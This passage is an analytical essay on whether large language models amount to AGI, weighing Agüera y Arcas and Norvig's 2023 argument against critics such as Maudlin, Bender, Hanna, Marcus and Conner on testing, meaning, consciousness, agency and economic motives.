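Agüera y Arcas and Norvig sort criticisms into two kinds. A prescriptive criticism is that an AGI must pass the test and also be built in a certain way. They reply that passing the test should be enough, and that if it isn't, the test should be amended. An empirical criticism is a prediction that a given method will not produce a system that passes. They respond that "the proof is in the pudding", and that a system that passes a well-constructed test automatically proves the critic wrong.

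Under this scheme, Chomsky and Marcus are mostly empirical critics, since both expect the models to keep failing at something. But passing a test shows only that the whole system works. If a model passes a mathematics test by calling a calculator or checking its steps with a proof checker, Marcus can cite the result as support for his view, because those tools manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

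The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a harder problem in a February 2026 comment on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could handle any task carried out through typed messages. It would list every possible conversation up to a given length, with a sensible next reply for each. Maudlin says nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who compiled it. Changing the test doesn't help, because the table also holds the right answers to the new one. So intelligence can't simply consist in giving the right answers. Ned Block published the best-known version of this thought experiment in 1981.

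The table is physically impossible. With 50 keys and conversations of 1,000 characters, it would need about 10^1699 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants this but thinks it doesn't matter. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system can produce the behaviour, how big it has to be is an open question, and that language models prove it can be fairly small. That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

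Size also matters more than he allows, because a real model is far too small to store the table and must produce most of its replies in some other way. Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that what matters is how well a system generalizes, and that a look-up table generalizes very poorly while a simulation generalizes very well. Asking new questions will therefore reveal any look-up table small enough to build.

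The usual defence of judging by behaviour is that we judge other people the same way, without looking inside their heads. Maudlin answers that we are justified in inferring how people think from what they say partly because we already know that they have human brains and, often, that they are not cheating with a phone. He compares this to a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not after learning that many people have been making imitation apples.

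This objection treats how an answer was produced as evidence of what the answer shows. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely on the same principle when they discount a model's law exam result because developers had tuned the model to that kind of question, although the same answers from a human candidate would have counted in full. The objection is neither prescriptive nor empirical in the essay's sense, because it doesn't require a system to be built a certain way or predict that it will fail.

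Maudlin goes further than this principle requires. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to convince him by itself, he said no. In his view, a machine must do something appropriately similar to what people do when they think. But he also says nobody yet understands how people think, so his standard is very hard to apply to a machine that works in an unfamiliar way.

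### Meaning and linguistic form

According to the essay, its critics hold that a statistical approach cannot produce true understanding "without explicit symbols". Bender replied on the podcast that she had never argued this. She claims that a system whose only input is linguistic form cannot learn meaning, whatever kind of representation it uses. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig link to her paper but describe its target as models trained "purely on language". Bender says this is also wrong, because language includes meaning, which the training text lacks. Her complaint is fair, and their point that networks can learn symbols does not answer her argument.

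The argument comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker can use *e* to communicate. For them, understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. A model trained only on text is given many examples of *e* and none of *i*, so they argue that it has nothing to learn the relation from.

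They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only answer with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it has no idea what coconuts or ropes are. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help.

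Bender and Koller also tested a real model, GPT-2. They had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. This prediction soon failed. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year and had trained only to predict text, achieved the 80% score on three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite.

One can still say that GPT-3 added correctly without knowing what numbers are. Bender and Koller reason similarly about translation, writing that if models trained on separate texts in two languages ever translated accurately, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. But if every success is explained this way, the argument no longer yields any predictions and becomes prescriptive in the essay's sense. Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems trained only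 to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, from data that labels how sentences relate, or from program code that includes tests with inputs and expected outputs. Many frontier models of 2023 had learned from human ratings, and some from images, so the argument applied to them only in part.

Agüera y Arcas later answered that text conveys more about the world than Bender and Koller suppose. He approved the Poggio Lab interviewer's summary of his view, which was that people invented language to share their hidden mental states, that it compresses their models of the world, and that it can express what they perceive through every sense. On this view, a language model does receive sensory input, though indirectly. Agüera y Arcas concedes that learning this way is inefficient. A model needs vast amounts of text to work out how objects are arranged in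 space, and he expects one that also learned from video, or by moving around, to do better with less.

The two positions are closer than they seem. A system could plausibly learn from text alone that orange is nearer to red than to blue, that rope is flexible and that coconuts are hard, but not which object on the beach is the coconut. Since the essay claims competence only at tasks that people can pose and answer in words, the first kind of knowledge covers most of what those tasks require. A robot would be seriously limited without the second kind.

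### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, revived the essay's conclusion for newer models. The four authors, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, argue that evidence of intelligence accumulates from behaviour and that no single test is decisive. Johnson, in the university's account of the article, describes three tiers of evidence:

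- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues argue that language models have reached the first two, and that the third cannot be a requirement because few people reach it. Johnson mentions a San Diego experiment of March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The result suggests that the judges were responding to some quality other than being human, and perhaps other than intelligence.

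Agüera y Arcas and Norvig deal with mechanism mainly through definitions. To have a model of the world, they write, a system needs only to be able to say what would happen if circumstances were different. The philosopher Ali Hasan pointed out on Daily Nous that this does not answer John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rule books. The answers could be correct even about hypothetical cases, but Searle would still deny that anyone in the room understood them.

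Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, describes a letter to Nature objecting that human minds and language models are not directly comparable. Engineers designed the models and know what they trained them to do, but they do not know in any detail how a trained model arrives at its answers. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego authors, says that "we do not understand why we were successful". The workings that matter for this dispute are still largely unknown in both people and models.

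The main reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a response in Nature. They argue that different processes can produce similar outputs, so behaviour alone does not show whether a system has judgment or can correct its errors. Their classic case is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, and then did so with photographs they had never seen. This does not show that the pigeons could reason abstractly, but the way to find out is to give them other tasks. If a difference in mechanism affects what an animal or a machine can do, a wider range of tests should reveal it.

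For a modern case they cite *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. Six language models classified 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable based on their homepages. The models agreed with NewsGuard's professional raters on 85% to 97% of the sites NewsGuard rated unreliable, but two models also classified about a third of the reliable sites as unreliable.

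Loru and colleagues then had 50 people without expert training and agents running on Google's Gemini follow the same procedure for 27 Italian-language sites. Each chose five criteria out of six, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured openness about who owns the site, which people often put last, while people gave more weight to emotive language and professional writing.

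This shows a difference in stated criteria, but it is a poor example of different processes producing similar outputs. The models' verdicts resembled those of the professionals, but the criteria differed between the agents and untrained people. Those two groups also reached different verdicts, with the agents rejecting 77% of the sites that people thought reliable. The people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's, and the agents' interest in ownership is closer to professional practice. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that human evaluators often withheld firm judgment when evidence was thin, yet the procedure required everyone to give a verdict of reliable or unreliable.

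Another result from the same study supports them better. The models' ratings were nearly as good when they saw only a site's web address, without its content. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.78 instead of 0.86, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 instead of 0.79. The models may therefore have based much of their ratings on the outlet's reputation rather than on the page itself. People also rely on reputation, but a rater who relies on nothing else won't notice when a good newspaper gets worse.

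### What the proofs of 2026 change

Language models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention isolated successes with problems left by Paul Erdős, but discount them for two reasons. Some Erdős problems are open because they are obscure rather than deep, and mathematicians such as Terence Tao had said that the results mainly reflected fast searching and recombining of known techniques.

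The first reason was soon out of date. In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that AI still could not write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The AI proof on the equations of fluid motion came in September, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to Scientific American. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), which maintain the proof checker Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Both problems were well known.

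The charge that Claude only recombines known techniques is harder to settle. In August, three months before the Riemann proof, Anthropic described another of Claude's results as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. That result was a by-product of a failed attempt on the same problem, and Anthropic's description of it is compatible with Tao's. But human proofs also build on known techniques, and if recombining them was enough to settle famous open problems, recombination is a much greater ability than critics imply when they use the word.

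Buckmaster's comparison could also suggest that the models are narrow, because Deep Blue is the essay's example of a narrow system. But the models behind the new proofs also converse and write software, so they are not narrow in that way. Even so, a proof checker catches every error in a proof, and nothing comparable exists for rating newspapers or advising a patient. The proofs refute the claim that language models can only do mathematics that experts had neglected, but they do not address the complaint that models are unreliable where evidence is uncertain and nobody can check the answer.

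### The missing ingredients

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept part of this list. Agüera y Arcas considers long-term memory unsolved. A current model can hold a text about as long as *The Lord of the Rings* in its prompt, but when a user changes course several times, the abandoned instructions stay there and the answers get worse. Agents work around the problem by saving notes to files, which he compares to a person with memory problems relying on a notebook. He also suspects that current designs make it hard for models to build new behaviours out of old ones.

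Norvig's own list is better reasoning and a better connection to the physical world. He told Digital Disruption that the first chatbots, which produced one word after another without pausing to think, seemed to him less like artificial intelligence than like an "artificial politician". Newer models that try several approaches, criticize them and compare the results seem "much more like intelligence". The remark is partly a joke, but it fits poorly with the essay, because most chatbots of 2023 worked in the first way and Norvig is judging them here by how they produce an answer.

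Norvig says that he and Yann LeCun largely agree about what current AI is missing. LeCun wants to abandon the present approach and start again, while Norvig expects the missing abilities to come from continued improvement of existing systems. The ENIAC comparison depends on Norvig being right, because engineers improved on ENIAC without abandoning the basic idea of a programmable machine.

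## Consciousness, human exceptionalism and economic motives

Some people would refuse to call a machine an AGI if it felt nothing, even if it passed every test and worked in whatever way its critics prefer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that the definition of AGI should leave out consciousness and sentience, and they treat agency as a separate question.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not formally define consciousness, sentience or agency, but their usage is fairly clear. They use "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, or experience "on the inside". The philosophical zombie in the thought experiment they mention behaves just like a person but has no such experience. They use "sentience" almost as a synonym, and it covers feelings such as pain. An agent acts on its own purposes, while a tool serves those of its maker or user.

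### Why the essay leaves consciousness out

No test for consciousness in a machine is generally accepted. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that the proposed measures rest either on theories no evidence could refute or on features of the human brain. Someone who thinks that pain requires nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect injury, can make informed guesses about whether apes feel pain but has nothing to look for in a neural network.

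Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't settle the question. They call this a Rorschach test, because believers in AI sentience will accept a "yes" and everyone else will call it parroting. The answer also depends on how developers tuned the model and how the user words the question. OpenAI and Google trained ChatGPT and Bard to say that they are not conscious, so a denial from either model is no more informative than a "yes" would be.

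These difficulties would not be enough by themselves, since a property can be hard to detect and still be essential. The argument depends more on their remaining point, that no finding about consciousness would change how well a model does any task. If researchers proved that GPT-4 felt nothing, it would still give the same answers to the same sums. If certain abilities do require consciousness, an unconscious model would lack them, and ordinary tests would reveal the gap without anyone having to measure consciousness. The argument will not persuade people who, like Searle, deny that performance is enough for intelligence.

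On the podcast, Alex Hanna applauds Agüera y Arcas and Norvig for separating consciousness from intelligence, though she is hostile to almost everything else in the essay. They also say it is arbitrary, and "rooted in untestable spiritual beliefs", to claim in advance that nonbiological systems cannot be intelligent or conscious. Hanna doubts that the two sides are as symmetrical as this suggests. The statement also treats intelligence and consciousness alike, although Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want to keep them separate. By their own standard, tests can refute the claim that machines cannot be intelligent, but no test can refute the claim that machines cannot be conscious or the claim that they are.

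Agüera y Arcas has since made the second of those claims himself. In a Long Now Foundation essay about his book, he argues that animals learn to model whatever matters to their survival, such as fruit, and that other animals are harder to model because they model the observer in return (Agüera y Arcas, 2025). A creature that applies this skill to itself acquires a model of a self and an awareness of its own awareness, which he calls self-consciousness. Because a helpful chatbot has to model the user, the assistant it is playing, and the user's idea of that assistant, he concludes that current models are conscious "in this account".

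Agüera y Arcas rejects philosophical zombies by analogy: nobody imagines a "fruit zombie" that picks the right fruit without recognizing it, because recognizing fruit is simply the ability to pick it out. The analogy assumes that consciousness is also just an ability, which is what the zombie thought experiment calls into question. Closer To Truth's *Agüera y Arcas's Computational Functionalism* quotes the book as saying that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, "is the origin and mechanism of consciousness". On that theory, the 2023 article's separation of intelligence from consciousness no longer holds, because if consciousness is that ability, an AI model that lacks it will do badly at the whole class of tasks that require it.

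Agüera y Arcas had already expressed his 2025 view in the journal *Daedalus* in 2022, where he suggested that learning complex sequences and interacting socially might be enough for general intelligence, including consciousness. The essay with Norvig is therefore more cautious than what he wrote alone before and after it. That caution helps the essay, because a reader can accept its claim about AGI without accepting his theory of consciousness.

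### Agency and the million-dollar test

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use a screwdriver as their example of something that is "just a tool". Its purpose is to drive screws, but any agency belongs to its maker or user. They accept the same reasoning for an AI system that only recognizes printed characters or synthesizes speech. They think it fits a frontier model less well, because the model's skills go beyond what its programmers or users imagined, and it can write prompts for itself and then act on them.

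Agüera y Arcas and Norvig develop the point with a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Suleyman objects that the Turing test does not show whether a system can plan over "abstract time horizons", which he considers key to human intelligence (Fortune, 2023). In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, he proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI might find out what is selling on Amazon, generate designs for a product, and send them to a manufacturer it found on Alibaba. It would then agree a contract by email, write the listing, and keep changing the product and the marketing as buyers responded. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that the models of 2023 could do all of this in principle, and that models able to carry out the whole operation reliably were probably imminent. They say that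 such a system "no longer seems much like a screwdriver".

Suleyman's test, in which an AI must make ten times its money in a few months, is a poor test of general intelligence. Most people could not do this, so failing would be weak evidence that an AI lacks general intelligence, and an AI might pass with one lucky product. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig find it dubious to equate "capable" with "capitalist". Suleyman, however, proposes the test to find out what an AI can do in the world, not to measure its intelligence.

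It works better as an illustration of agency, but only the kind needed to choose how to reach a goal someone else has set. The AI chooses the product, supplier and price itself, but a person told it to make a million dollars.

The distinction matters for the dilemma that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pose next. If showing agency amounts to being conscious, they argue, then frontier models are conscious; if the models are not conscious, then agency does not require consciousness. A critic can avoid the dilemma by denying that the models have agency, which the essay has not shown. A few lines earlier, it says only that the question of whether they do "requires more careful consideration". If agency means choosing steps towards a goal that someone else has set, even Deep Blue had a little, and hardly anyone would claim that it was conscious. If agency means having goals of one's own, the retail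 example does not show that the models have it, so the dilemma does not arise.

### Goals of one's own and the oracle

Some people think that a generally intelligent system must have agency in this stronger sense. In a February 2026 comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner wrote that such a system must plausibly be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations, and adapt as it pursues them. If so, he thinks, language models are not generally intelligent and never could be.

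Chen and colleagues, whose Nature article he was discussing, concede that present models do not form independent goals or act unprompted. Even coding agents typically wait for a user to start a task. But Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility, but should not be conflated with intelligence just because people have both.

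Conner replies that none of this addresses the concern. He describes the view that autonomy is necessary for *general* intelligence, and saying that the two are different does not show that general intelligence can exist without autonomy. He also accuses Chen and colleagues of sliding from "general intelligence" to "intelligence" when they argue that people would call a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat intelligent. The oracle example is open to the same objection. Most people would probably agree that the oracle is intelligent in some sense, but the article is about general intelligence, which it first describes as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Noticing that a plan has stopped making sense and deciding what to do instead seems to be one of those tasks.

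Chen and colleagues could answer that an oracle can do this too, provided somebody asks it whether the plan still makes sense. It lacks the tendency to raise the question itself. The two sides disagree about whether that tendency is part of intelligence or only a fact about how people use the system, and the oracle example does not settle this. But Conner's conclusion is too strong. Even if general intelligence requires forming goals, the fact that current models act only when prompted does not show that no language model could form any.

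The objection is less of a threat to the 2023 essay, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limit their boldest claim to tasks that people can pose in words, and such tasks already come with a goal.

### Are the doubters defending human specialness?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest that sceptics unmoved by test results may be unwilling to accept any evidence. They attribute this partly to a wish to keep something special about the human spirit, and compare it to people's earlier reluctance to accept that the Earth is not the centre of the universe. Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the Nature article, made the same comparison in 2026. Johnson quotes him as saying that the topic is emotionally charged "because it challenges human exceptionalism".

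Even if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that wounded pride makes people doubt that AGI has arrived, that would not make the doubters wrong. A false claim that machines had caught up with people would offend human pride just as much as a true one. Pride made some people resist Copernicus, but astronomers had to observe the planets to find out whether he was right.

Marcus and Davis described the essay's treatment of doubters as a "long, condescending discussion" of why some "pitifully confused people" will not admit the obvious. Bender pointed out on the podcast that the question "Why the reluctance to acknowledge AGI?" presupposes that there is an AGI to acknowledge. Bender and Hanna observe that none of the four possible reasons the essay gives for this reluctance is that its claim is false. The closest is healthy scepticism about metrics, which allows that the evidence may be weak.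 But Marcus and Davis had objected that the models could not multiply five-digit numbers, which is a reason for doubt that does not depend on believing humans are special.

The charge of human exceptionalism also doesn't fit some of the people it is aimed at. Conner says that no serious expert he knows of thinks intelligence requires a *human* body, and that many happily call some molluscs intelligent. Tim Maudlin, who thinks that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence, says he would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved as people did. He may be mistaken, but his preference depends on how a being came about, not on whether it is human or carbon-based. Hanna even welcomes the idea of challenging humanity's place at the centre, which she says Indigenous scholars have discussed for the sake of a better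 relationship with the Earth. But she doesn't think that building AGI is a way to do it.

In 2026 Agüera y Arcas aimed the charge more directly at experts. He told the Poggio Lab, as an anecdotal observation, that ordinary people are comfortable calling language models intelligent and specialists are the ones with qualms. He suggested, "a little cynically", that a "smarty-pants researcher" may be more invested in being exceptionally intelligent. In the Long Now essay he had supported a similar remark with a 2024 paper by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming. According to its title, however, that paper is about whether people attribute *consciousness* to language models, which he and Norvig had said to keep separate from intelligence.

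Even if the public and the experts do differ in this way, the difference could also arise because experts spend more time looking for failures and ordinary users may be more open to the Chauncey Gardiner effect.

### The economic argument

The essay's fourth and last reason is concern about the economic consequences of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig observe that society has long given some kinds of work more status for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Programming began as "women's work" and gained pay and prestige only when men came to dominate it in the 1970s.

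Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask how people would have reacted if AGI had arrived "on schedule" after the summer of 1956, when researchers met at Dartmouth College to work on machines that could use language and improve themselves. Most Americans were optimistic about technology then, they write, because its gains were spreading widely, though not equitably by race or gender. By 2023, they say, this "redistributive pump" was running in reverse. The complaint that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", a phrase Hanna traces to Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*, seems to them to reflect economic insecurity.

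Hanna calls this history colour-blind. The 1950s were also the years of Jim Crow segregation, when Black Americans made progress only through a mass movement. She sees today's inequality as a continuation of that period, not a reversal of it. The essay concedes part of this in its clause about race and gender, but it still treats the optimism of "the majority" as the mood of the country. At most, the comparison shows that if the same machine would have delighted people in 1956 and alarmed them in 2023, neither reaction is good evidence of whether it is intelligent.

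Agüera y Arcas and Norvig appeal to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who warned against drawing conclusions about what ought to be from statements about what is. They accuse their opponents of mixing up what AGI should be with what it is. They say people should ask directly who benefits, who is harmed, and how to share the gains fairly, "instead of denying the reality of AGI". Bender replies that AGI doesn't exist, and that insisting it does confuses the debate about what ought to happen. On that question, Hanna argues that nobody should build AGI at all. Both can ask who benefits without accepting the label, because a worker replaced by a chatbot has lost her job whether or not the chatbot is generally intelligent.

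Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that "AGI" is a vague term that helps technology executives attract billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability, and that it provides cover for abandoning the social contract. Their examples include Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, who promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the White House launch of Stargate, an AI infrastructure investment programme. They also cite Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for the view that AI's emissions need not worry anyone because AGI will solve climate change. They say that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of whoever writes them. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues also reject profit as a criterion, because they regard profitability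 as a possible result of general intelligence and not part of its definition.

Most of these examples are promises about a future machine, so they don't fit the 2023 essay well. Anyone who thinks today's chatbots are already AGI, even though they invent court cases, has less reason to expect AGI to fix the climate. But the essay did count Bard, a Google product, as AGI while Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google. If economic insecurity discredits the doubters, his salary discredits him, and the same reasoning would count against Bender and Hanna, who recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article. None of these motives is evidence about what a model can do, such as whether it can multiply. Motive should count for more when outsiders have to take someone's word, as they did in 2023 about GPT-4's training data.
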